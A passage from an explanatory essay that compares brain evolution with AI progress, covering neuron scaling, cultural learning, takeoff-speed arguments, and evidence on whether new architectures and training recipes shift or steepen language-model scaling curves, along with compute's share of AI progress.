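Shulman answers that intelligence may benefit such animals less. He says that in people, IQ correlates with success at work at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors, but only about 0.2 for simple manual labour. For an elephant or an orca, which has no hands, the equivalent might be 0.1 or 0.05, which would make intelligence 4 to 10 times less beneficial. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person. If energy use rises with the 3/4 power of body mass, the same increase in brain tissue takes about a sixteenth as large a share of an elephant's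 energy, which more than offsets the lower benefit. Shulman had worried about the same problem and said the explanations he had found were still not fully satisfying. Dinosaurs are slightly easier to explain, since a cold-blooded animal has only about a tenth of the energy budget of a mammal its size.

Shulman also pointed out that the innovation in primates and birds may have been in hardware. Packing neurons more tightly reduces the mass per neuron and shortens the distance signals travel. This explanation fits Yudkowsky's timing but not his emphasis on algorithms.

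Yudkowsky objects that neuron counts cannot reveal better wiring. The objection is strong because Herculano-Houzel's method dissolves the wiring before counting the neurons. Two computers with the same number of transistors can differ greatly in what they can do. Humans have a normal number of neurons for a primate, which shows that they did not need a new way of packing cells, but their circuits could still have changed.

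Researchers have looked for such changes in the proportions of the brain. Muehlhauser asked Herculano-Houzel about a study by Smaers and Soligo, in which a component closely tied to brain size accounted for only 25.8% of the variation in neural structures among primates. Great apes and humans also differed from other primates in the share of the brain taken up by particular regions, including parts of the prefrontal system, which is important for planning. Herculano-Houzel thought the differences were very small and saw no conflict with her own results, because a region can expand relative to others and still have the usual number of neurons for its mass. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) describes work by Gabi and colleagues that found no relative expansion in the number of prefrontal neurons in primate and human evolution. This is evidence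 against one popular explanation of how the human brain might be better, but it too is based only on cell counts.

### Brain size among people

If brain size mattered a great deal, people with larger brains should tend to be more intelligent. Shulman puts the correlation between brain volume and cognitive ability at 0.3 to 0.4, after correcting for measurement error in the cognitive tests. Squared, that means differences in volume account for only 9% to 16% of the variation in ability. One genetic study found a correlation of 0.24 between the genetic influences on the two traits.

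A modest correlation between brain size and intelligence among people is compatible with a large effect between species, because human brains differ little in size compared with the threefold gap between people and chimpanzees. Christiano extrapolated the human relationship to a chimpanzee-sized brain and estimated a gap of about four standard deviations, equivalent to an IQ of 40. The result is the same if one standard deviation of brain volume is 10% and adds 0.35 standard deviations of ability, since a threefold difference is about 11.5 successive 10% increases. But this assumes the whole correlation is causal and extends it far beyond normal human brains. Yudkowsky also doubted that people with an IQ of 40 were a fair comparison, since many have suffered some kind of damage and don't just have a smaller version of a typical brain.

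Most of the genetic variation in ability must come from something other than brain volume. Shulman suggests harmful mutations, the length of childhood, curiosity, and willingness to follow a long chain of thought. In machine learning, the corresponding factors would be model size, training experience, and the reward a system learns from. He leans towards this view but doesn't think it is clearly established.

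Cotra asked why, if evolution's key innovation came long before humans, its counterpart in AI should still lie in the future. That counterpart might be the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's connections. AI would then already be in the phase where gains come mainly from growth. The analogy can't settle this, because nobody knows which AI invention corresponds to the change in early primates, and there may have been more than one such change. Christiano was open to the idea that humans differed from their smaller-brained ancestors as much as Transformers differ from LSTMs, as long as Yudkowsky allowed for about ten changes of similar size earlier in evolution.

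### Are human neurons different?

Some evidence that human brains differ in more than size comes from their neurons. Surgeons treating epilepsy or brain tumours sometimes remove healthy tissue, and researchers can keep it alive long enough to record from its cells. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2021) compared large neurons from one layer of the cortex in ten mammals, from the Etruscan shrew to humans.

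*Beyond scaling* (2026) summarises measurements of ion channels, the pores through which a neuron's electrical currents flow. In nine species, larger neurons had more channels in each patch of membrane, just enough to keep the total current capacity of a cubic millimetre of cortex constant. Humans were an exception, and *One Disorder, Two Brains* (2026) puts the human value at about a quarter of the expected one. A review of such findings, *Vulnerability of Human Cerebellar Neurons to Degeneration in Ataxia-Causing Channelopathies* (2022), concludes that human neurons are not simply scaled-up versions of those in other mammals.

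Fewer open channels could save energy, because cells would have fewer ions to pump back. That energy might then have supported more neurons or more connections, but nobody has shown that this happened or that it made people more intelligent. The ten species included monkeys but no apes other than humans, so the change may have come well before the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

Newer studies have found further differences, mostly by comparing people with mice. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* (2023) reports that human sodium and potassium channels behave quite differently from mouse channels and help neurons keep signalling quickly. *Adaptations of the axon initial segment in fast-spiking interneurons* (2025) examined cells that restrain their neighbours. The human cells fired at a lower voltage threshold because they lacked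 certain potassium channels where the signal starts. This seems to make up for the slower electrical response of the human cell body. If so, it helps the circuit keep working at human scale, and the same change might do little for a mouse.

Some human neurons can do more than their mouse counterparts without a new design. *Human Purkinje cells outperform mouse Purkinje cells* (2024) studied the large output neurons of the cerebellum. The human cells had more complex branches and greater computing capacity, but they looked like rescaled versions of the mouse cells, and the computer models for both species used the same set of ion channels.

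Mahon (2024), in *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, nevertheless found remarkable consistency across the main groups of mammals in their types of neuron, the neurons' electrical properties and the way they form circuits. Humans have more neurons with longer branches, but so do most large-brained species. Human neurons do seem to differ in some details, though comparisons with mice cannot show which differences are specific to humans and which are shared with other primates or other large-brained mammals.

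### Changes of architecture

A brain could also improve by organising its parts differently. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) propose that the major transitions in the evolution of cognition were changes in computational architecture, meaning the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow that a nervous system can use. Control flow is how parts of the system coordinate and influence one another. According to *Moral considerability of brain organoids from the perspective of computational architecture* (2024), their theory describes five such architectures, each of which determines what abilities can evolve next.

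They borrow an example from computer science. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. With 100 states, it can check whether brackets match only up to about 100 levels of nesting, and adding states only raises that limit. A machine with expandable memory can handle any depth with one short program. Someone who judged the machines by their number of components might wrongly conclude that the first was better.

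An architectural transition would be a change of design class, which would make Yudkowsky's wiring objection concrete. But the theory classifies nervous systems and does not show that such a transition separated humans from chimpanzees. The similarities Mahon describes make a recent reorganisation of the whole cortex less likely, but the way its regions work together could still have changed.

### Learning from other people

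If the great apes follow the usual primate scaling rule, a gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a person has about three times as many as a gorilla. The two increases are proportionally about the same, but only the second led to writing, science and cities. Pope and Cannell both attribute the difference mainly to culture.

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Pope argues that most of what other animals learn disappears when they die, and only genetic changes reliably reach their descendants. Humans also pass on part of what they learn. Pope assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one per generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do.

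The figure is very rough, since an adjustment in a brain and a step of evolution are different things, but the argument would still work if the figure were 100 times too high. In Pope's account, brains had been improving steadily, through growth, better algorithms or both, but this had little visible effect while each generation had to learn almost everything anew. Then people became able to pass on enough knowledge, and their abilities rose abruptly without an abrupt change in the brain. He thinks AI has no comparable untapped source of gains, since developers already put most of their compute into one large training run instead of millions of small ones whose results they discard.

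Cannell makes a similar point about data. A chimpanzee learns from one lifetime of experience, while a person who learns a language also gets a compressed version of what many earlier people learned. He estimates that the human brain has perhaps ten times the effective training compute of a chimpanzee's. Size contributes a factor of three, a longer childhood a factor of two, and changes in architecture a little. Size and learning time would then account for about 78% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. He thinks this extra compute helped make language possible.

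One critic asked Cannell why, if a chimpanzee's brain gained language by growing, an even larger brain would not gain something equally important. Cannell expects it to gain new skills and knowledge, but not another change as fundamental as the shift from learning within a single life to learning from a whole population. He accepts that more such transitions could happen, but rejects the idea that size automatically brings them. That distinction is reasonable, although we may be no more able to foresee the next transition than a chimpanzee was to foresee language.

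Culture also can't be the whole explanation, because something about human brains allows children to absorb it. It is hard to identify what originally made this possible because, as *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out, humans have evolved for roughly ten thousand generations in conditions that culture shaped. Children's unusual ability to absorb knowledge may be a result of culture rather than its original cause. Unusual ion channels, and even the large number of neurons in the cortex, may also be results of culture.

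### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano offers another reason that a small change in the brain could have had such large effects. Natural selection did not favour chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so simple changes might still have made them much better at technology. A chimpanzee's brain could be close to its efficiency frontier for a chimpanzee's life but far from the frontier for building computers.

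Christiano adds that evolution cannot look ahead. Culture is very valuable to a group over many generations, but an individual who passes on knowledge may gain little. Progress is usually gradual on whatever a process selects for but can be sudden on everything else. AI developers select for usefulness directly, so he expects usefulness to improve more smoothly than human abilities did.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, divides Christiano's argument into two claims in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, both of which must be true for the argument to work. He gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that makes their systems much more capable. If the claims were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15%, although Ngo stresses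 that his numbers are very rough.

Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gives 45% credence to Christiano's explanation that natural selection did not directly favour such culture. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, and either might cheat the other. But chimpanzees and other animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite similar problems, often starting among relatives.

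He gives 40% to the idea that culture is not very useful to animals with weaker general and social abilities. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, individuals before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about 20. A modest increase in general ability could therefore make culture much more valuable, and AI systems might cross a similar threshold even if developers had been aiming at usefulness all along. He gives the remaining 15% to the possibility that advanced cultural skills are too complex for animals to acquire without human-level general and social abilities.

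Ngo doubts the second claim because of how people develop AI. Researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early ones. Most of a modern network's abilities also come from training rather than from deliberate design. If developers train on tasks that are easy to measure, they may get different abilities from the ones they wanted, as happened with evolution.

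Such an oversight can matter more as compute grows. Ngo thinks new ideas in AI used to substitute for compute, when much of the work was building in knowledge of a particular task, but may now multiply its effect. If so, an idea that researchers overlook while compute keeps growing would bring a larger jump when someone finds it. Early primates' more efficient way of adding neurons worked like this, since it helped little in a small brain but a great deal in one the size of ours.

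## Does a new architecture shift the scaling curve or change its slope?

Most improvements to language models shift the scaling curve down without changing its slope, but a few seem to have made it steeper. A shift reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, whereas a steeper slope reduces it by a larger factor the more compute a developer has, much as the primate scaling rule saves more brain mass in brains with more neurons.

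### How the gain grows when exponents differ

Suppose an old design follows L = A₁·C^(−α₁) and a new one follows L = A₂·C^(−α₂), where L is the loss above the floor. If the new design reaches some loss with compute C, the old one needs C′ to match it, where

A₁·C′^(−α₁) = A₂·C^(−α₂)

Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

C′/C = (A₁/A₂)^(1/α₁) × C^(α₂/α₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If they are 0.05 and 0.06, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a 100,000-fold rise in compute multiplies the gain by ten.

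This version measures the gain against the new design's compute. Gundlach and colleagues measure it against the old design's compute, which changes the exponent to 1 − α₁/α₂. In the same example, a 100,000-fold rise in the old design's compute multiplies the gain by about 6.8. Both figures come from the same two curves, so anyone comparing papers has to check which convention each one uses.

The floor makes a large gain in compute look small on a graph of total loss. Suppose both designs have a loss of 1.00 above a floor of 1.9 at 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the old design has a total loss of 2.46 and the new one 2.40. The difference is only 2.5%, but the old design would need ten times as much compute to match the new one. Fitting straight lines to the total losses, without subtracting the floor, would put the gain at about sixfold instead of tenfold.

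The formula also assumes that both designs have the same floor. If the old design cannot learn some pattern in the text at all, its floor is higher, and no amount of compute would let it match the new design at losses below that floor.

### LSTMs and Transformers

The best-documented change of slope came with the move from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores what it has read in a fixed-size memory, while a Transformer can access every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters on the same web text, using the same tokenizer. Each model was trained on 40 tokens per parameter, so the runs used very roughly 6×10¹⁴ to 2×10¹⁷ FLOP.

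They chose learning rates separately for each architecture by testing eight candidates at each of 11 model widths and fitting a rule for how the best rate changes with size. They then fitted a power law with a floor of 1.9 to the lowest loss each family reached at each budget.

| Model | Exponent α | Constant A |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with one layer | 0.067 | 39.7 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 | 74.9 |
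| Transformer with current components | 0.093 | 86.2 |

The LSTM has the lower constant, but its loss falls more slowly as compute increases. If the fitted lines held for much smaller models, they would cross at around 10¹³ FLOP, and the LSTM would be the better design below that point.

In the first version of the paper, which Forethought summarises, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷, and extrapolating to the compute used when the Transformer appeared in 2017 gave 91. In the revised version of November 2026, these figures are 7.9, 29 and about 77. The revised exponents also imply that the gain grows with compute, by a factor of about 3.6 for every hundredfold rise in the LSTM's compute.

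The first two figures in each version lie within or close to the range of the experiments, and the third is an extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also extrapolate much further, to 1.3×10²² FLOP, which was a large training budget in 2023 and is about 65,000 times the largest run in the study. They estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers was worth a factor of 352 at that scale.

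A small error in the slope makes a large difference over that distance. The researchers kept the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed and varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. Their estimate of total algorithmic gains by 2023, of which this switch is the largest part, ranged from 485 to 35,860. The central estimate also fell from 6,930 in the abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning to 3,360 in the revised paper.

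The margin of error on each fitted exponent is at most 0.001, so most of the uncertainty comes from elsewhere. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. Training carried errors back through at most 32 tokens in the LSTMs, which may have hurt their performance, although the 128-token sequences also gave the Transformers little chance to use their ability to handle longer contexts. The team used one-layer LSTMs because two layers did worse at every size tested, but it is hard to know whether that would still be true at 10²² FLOP, where nobody has trained a comparable LSTM.

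*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives some outside support for a growing advantage. Based on a literature review, it estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times or more at large scale, which fits the direction of the trend but is well below 352. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer has the steeper curve over the range they cover, but they give only a rough estimate of how large its advantage was in 2023.

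### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Changing the training recipe can change the slope even when the architecture stays the same. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Under this rule, a tenfold increase in compute makes the model 5.4 times larger and the text only 1.9 times longer. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis.

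Chinchilla's scaling law gives the loss for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

Under Kaplan's rule, D grows only as C^0.27, so the part of the loss due to too little text falls as C^(−0.27 × 0.28), or C^(−0.076). With the best division of compute, the whole loss above the floor falls as C^(−0.154), about twice as steeply. At large budgets, too little text causes most of the loss above the floor under Kaplan's rule. By the formula for differing exponents, the gain from switching to the best division then grows as the old method's compute to the power 1 − 0.076/0.154, or about 0.51.

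Gundlach and colleagues derive an expression for the gain at any budget from these equations. It gives the following values.

| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

At 10¹⁹ FLOP the two rules happen to give nearly the same model, so switching gains nothing. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer who followed the old rule would waste about 94% of the compute. This calculation treats Chinchilla's law as exactly true, and nobody has trained a series of models under the old rule to check the numbers at the top of the range.

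The mistake seems to have come largely from Kaplan's group leaving out embedding parameters, which make up the table that turns each token into a list of numbers. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* found, with Transformers of only two layers, that including or excluding this table explains a major part of the disagreement between the two rules. The table makes up a much larger share of a small model than of a large one, so leaving it out distorts the trend.

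This case is hard to credit to design or scale alone, because the idea took no extra resources to apply, but most of its value came from growth in compute.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Researchers disagree about whether mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their subnetworks (the "experts") for each token, shift the scaling curve or change its slope. The constant factor of two that Gundlach and colleagues use is an upper estimate. They took it from earlier comparisons, one of which reported slightly less than 2.

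Other work suggests that the gain grows with scale. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the experts as well as their number. They found that the efficiency gap over dense models, which use every parameter for every token, widens with model size and training budget. They also found that the usual practice of making each expert as large as the layer it replaces is almost never the best choice. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) trained more than 300 models and found that the efficiency gain follows a power law in both compute and the fraction of the network that is active. Its formula predicted a more than sevenfold gain for a model with 17.5 billion parameters, and the trained model achieved it.

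Forethought reads these two studies as implying gains of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7 at 10²² FLOP, respectively. If the gain grows with compute, both figures can't be right for similar models, so the size of the effect is uncertain even if its direction is not. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) expresses gains as savings, where a saving of 40% means a gain of 1.67. A gain of 2 is a saving of 50%, and a gain of 7 is 86%.

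Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers hold fixed. As a model grows, a developer can keep the number of experts the same, or add more and use a smaller fraction of them. A theoretical paper, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), gives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constant, not the exponent. The best amount of text per active parameter may also differ between mixture-of-experts and dense models, in which case a test that trains both on the amount that suits a dense model would understate the gain. Gundlach and colleagues now say that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might be scale-dependent, but they leave these out because their study ends in 2023.

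### Changes that only shift the curve

Most changes to the Transformer have had much smaller effects. To measure them, Gundlach and colleagues took a current Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older alternative. For each ablation, they retuned the learning rate, then compared how much compute the versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
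|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each block instead of its output | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation | 1.17 |
| A different learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Training with plain gradient descent also gave nearly the same slope as training with AdamW, the usual optimiser, so even AdamW's fairly large gain looks like a shift of the curve.

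The gain from several changes made together was smaller than the product of their separate gains. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with four older components (normalisation, activation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule). Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the current Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the fitted curves gave a factor of only 1.33. With the move from LSTMs included, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor 7.9. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in the original Model T because the other parts do not suit it. Removing one component from a system built around it therefore exaggerates that component's contribution.

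The size of the exaggeration depends on the method. In a comparison of individual training runs instead of fitted curves, the current Transformer was 2.7 times as efficient as the retro one, which is still below 3.55 but much closer to it. Josephson reports a combined gain of about 3.5 from three changes that help at every scale, tested on a larger model of 165 million parameters. One of the three was FlashAttention, which leaves the operation count unchanged, so the 3.5 figure isn't directly comparable with gains in FLOP.

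*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) calls it conventional wisdom that architecture affects only the constant in a scaling law, not the exponent, and traces this view to a 2017 study by Hestness and colleagues. Data seem to affect the exponent more than architecture does. Hoffmann's group measured an exponent of 0.154 with its own text and tokenizer, compared with 0.093 for the Transformers in the LSTM experiment. That difference is more than twice the gap between LSTMs and Transformers, although it also reflects everything else that differed between the studies.

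A few changes become less useful as compute grows. Forethought cites a study of data filtering, which removes low-quality text before training. Filtering helped at small compute budgets, but the benefit shrank as compute grew, and with enough compute it was best not to filter.

### Recent alternatives to the standard Transformer

Several groups have now tested rival architectures in much larger runs. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model closely based on its Transformer, Olmo 3. In three-quarters of the layers, a modern recurrent mechanism with a fixed-size memory replaces attention, the mechanism that uses information from earlier tokens. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that the model matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 49% fewer. This makes it about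 1.5 times as token-efficient on the first measure and twice as efficient on the second.

The researchers also trained models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters to test whether the hybrid shifted the scaling curve or changed its slope. The exponents for the two designs were statistically indistinguishable. With the exponents fixed at 0.22 for both, the constant for data was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. At that exponent, a 12% lower constant means the Transformer needs 1.77 times as much text as the hybrid to bring the data part of the loss to the same level.

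Merrill and colleagues project that the savings in text will rise from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion. The evidence for this growth is weak, because the confidence interval for the projected difference in loss at 10²² FLOP includes zero. But the fits predicted the final losses of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%, and that of a 32-billion-parameter Transformer to within 1.7%.

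The hybrid can also do things that neither of its components can do alone. In one artificial task, a model had to track a changing set of pointers and use them to look up stored values. Transformers and purely recurrent models got worse as the task got harder, while the hybrid remained nearly perfect. Merrill and colleagues argue that such abilities let a model learn more from each token, which would lower the constant without changing the exponent. A new kind of ability can therefore come with an ordinary gain in efficiency.

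The LSTM has also returned as xLSTM, which is easier to train in parallel. For *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) made 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters and budgets from 2.8×10¹⁸ to 8.5×10²² FLOP. xLSTM had a lower loss than the Transformer at every budget, apparently because the same compute can train a larger xLSTM. With compute divided optimally between model size and training data, models of the same size had about the same loss, but the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, while the compute needed for xLSTM's memory grows only in proportion to it.

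Beck and colleagues trained both designs with settings adapted from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have suited the Transformers less well. Even so, the result suggests that the old LSTM's shallow slope came from its particular design and training, not from recurrence in general.

The clearest recent evidence for a steeper slope comes from making a model deeper during training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so Chen and colleagues reasoned that extra layers would be partly wasted early on. They began with fewer layers and added copies of the middle ones between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. They also tested a "boundary operator", which rescales the signal between groups of layers and adds back an early version of the input. In an ordinary Transformer, the signal grows as it passes through the layers, so later layers have progressively less influence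 on it.

The table compares their results with the two older changes of slope. The Kaplan figures are the calculated ones.

| Change | Rise in compute (FLOP) | Gain at the start | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | 7.9 | 29 |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 10²⁰ to 10²² | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Growing the model during training | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| Boundary operator alone | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 1.12 | 1.25 |
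| A deeper, narrower network | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Growing the model changes the curve's slope only slightly. A hundredfold rise in compute multiplies the gain from growing the model by about 1.2, while it multiplies the gain from switching from LSTMs by about 3.7. Chen and colleagues tested the trend with a run at eight times the largest compute used in the fit, and the loss was slightly better than predicted. On that second dataset the gain was 1.8, and they project 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP. The same model matched an estimated score for GPT-3 13B, a 2020 model, with about a twentieth of the compute. Since the controlled gain at that budget was only 1.8, most of the twentyfold difference must have come from better data and other changes since 2020.

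Their experiments also show how easily researchers can miss a change of slope. When they used the ordinary Transformer's settings to train the model with the boundary operator, that model's advantage in slope disappeared. Researchers may have missed real improvements for the same reason in earlier tests of unusual architectures, including some of the tests behind the conventional wisdom. They could also find a false improvement if they tune the new design carefully and the old one badly.

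A trend seen at small compute budgets can also stop at larger ones. Looped Transformers, which pass the signal through the same layers several times, are closely related to the models that Chen's team grew. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) compared them with ordinary Transformers at equal compute and found that the gap in loss changed with the budget at first but flattened at the largest budgets it tested, around 10¹⁹ FLOP.

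Which design scales better also depends on which resource is scarce. Chen and colleagues found that with plenty of fresh text, looping, or reusing the same layers, required more compute by a roughly constant factor. When they limited the models to 100 million tokens, repeated ten times, looping worked better because it adds depth without adding parameters that could memorise the text. It matched the best ordinary result with 2.2 times less compute, and the best number of loops rose from about one to about seven as the compute budget grew.

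Larger changes in slope may be possible outside language. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a form of attention that uses less compute raised a recommendation model's training exponent by a factor of 1.39. This is also the ratio between the exponents of Transformers and LSTMs, and it would make the gain grow as C^0.39. Recommendation models learn from long records of what people have clicked on and watched, so the result may not apply to text.

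### Slack that depends on scale

A change of slope means that a design's slack depends on how much compute it uses. Compared with a Transformer, the LSTM had a slack of about 8 at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and of perhaps several hundred at 2023 budgets if the extrapolation is roughly right. The slack grows because the best available design improves faster with compute than the LSTM does. Someone who had measured the LSTM's slack only in small models could have concluded that it was fairly close to the frontier, which would have been reasonable for small models but very misleading about large ones.

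Cannell's argument needs qualifying, because evidence that a brain or a network is near its frontier at its present size does not show that it would still be near the frontier at a thousand times that size. A design with a steeper curve may be barely ahead now but pull further ahead with scale. But a steeper curve helps only those with enough compute to move along it. Most of the Transformer's advantage in 2023 required both the invention and the compute. The extra compute would have produced much smaller gains with LSTMs, and without it, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer would have remained a roughly eightfold improvement.

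The benefit of training after the initial stage on text may also depend on scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model's successes, so a model too weak to solve any of the problems gets no rewards to learn from. Forethought thinks this method probably depends strongly on scale, but says nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with compute.

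It is less clear whether researchers need large budgets to find such inventions. Josephson argues that they do, because the most valuable methods can look unpromising in small models. Tom Davidson, who helped develop the measure of compute-equivalent gain, replies that researchers might extrapolate from smaller experiments. The LSTM study gives his view some support, since Gundlach and colleagues found the difference in slope with three days of final experiments on eight graphics processors. But they already knew which two designs to compare, and they could draw on years of other people's work on training Transformers well.

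## How much AI progress came from compute, and what if compute stopped growing?

By most estimates, growth in compute accounts for more than half of the progress in language models. Researchers usually credit the rest to better algorithms, but much of that progress also depended on compute, because the most valuable new methods save more compute in larger training runs. If compute stopped growing, developers would lose the gains from extra compute and some of the gains from new methods.

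### From 231 models to an eight-month halving time

Most estimates of algorithmic progress come from fitting curves to the record of past models. Ho and colleagues gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, whose training compute spans more than eight orders of magnitude. Each model had a score for predicting text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more effective every year:

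L = A/(N·e^(nt))^α + B/(D·e^(dt))^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is time in years. Better methods make parameters more effective at the rate n and data more effective at the rate d. Compute is roughly 6ND, so better methods raise effective compute at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2/(n + d) years. If n + d is 1.04, it halves every eight months, which makes models 2.8 times as efficient each year.

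The team tried about 90 versions of this model, and their preferred one gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Versions in which the exponents change over time fit almost as well, so the data cannot show whether new methods shifted the scaling curve or changed its slope.

The well-known 22,000-fold figure comes from extending this trend over the nine years from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive, and no model in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. Compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplying the two factors gives 22 billion, and compute accounts for 58% of that on a logarithmic scale.

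The halving time also depends on the fitted benefit of extra data, which will be wrong if developers with large datasets have unusually good or bad methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) points to a fitted exponent for data of about 0.04, far below the values from controlled experiments (Chinchilla's is 0.28). The estimate of progress divides by this exponent, so an exponent that is too low makes progress look too fast, perhaps by a factor of nine. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

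### Which inventions produced the gain?

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. The first version of their study uses experiments, extrapolations and published estimates to account for a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes, mostly the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, contribute a factor of 2,700, or 89% of the 6,930 on a logarithmic scale. The other changes together contribute a factor of about 2.6.

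The remaining factor of 3.2 between 6,930 and 22,000 might come from better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions. But this comparison understates the gap, because the 6,930 covers eleven years and the 22,000 covers only nine. At a halving time of eight months, the gain over eleven years would be about 93,000, which would leave a factor of 13 unexplained, or about 28 with the revised total of 3,360.

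The same study estimates the efficiency gain from 2017 to 2025, and Forethought uses this to ask what would have happened if compute had not grown. Efficiency improved by a factor of 21,400 with the actual growth in compute, but the same inventions would have improved it by a factor of only 155 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The halving times are about 7 and 13 months, respectively.

Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the Transformer. Of the 21,400-fold gain, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the Chinchilla correction a factor of nearly 10, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for everything else. A 2.5-fold gain over eight years is a halving time of about six years. Another eight years of 13-month halvings at fixed compute would therefore require another invention similar in importance to the Transformer.

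A trend line can therefore make one invention look like many, as Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, a method like Ho's would still have shown algorithmic gains every year.

### Why there is no unique split

Because these gains depend on scale, the order of counting again affects scale's share. Suppose a developer used LSTMs with 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2017 and current Transformers with 2×10²³ FLOP in 2025. Suppose also, as an approximation, that the gains of 155 and 21,400 apply to the compute the developer actually used. Compute then grew 200,000-fold, and effective compute, measured against the LSTM, grew 4.3 billion-fold.

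If the developer had adopted the new methods first, they would have contributed a factor of 155 and the extra compute a factor of 28 million, so scale's share would be 77% on a log scale. If the developer had bought the compute first, it would have contributed a factor of 200,000 and the methods 21,400, so scale's share would be 55%. The methods' contribution is 138 times larger in the second case. That extra gain requires both the methods and the compute, so no measurement can assign it to just one of them.

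A common compromise is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and averages each cause's contribution over every possible order of the causes. Here it assigns 66% to scale. With two causes, it equals the average Kumar and Russell used for countries.

Ho and colleagues calculated Shapley values for the fall in prediction error between pairs of real models. Scaling contributed about 59% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, and 81% of the improvement from the same network to GPT-3. Across their comparisons, scaling's share ranged from 60% to 95%. These are shares of the fall in prediction error, so they are not directly comparable with the 58% for effective compute.

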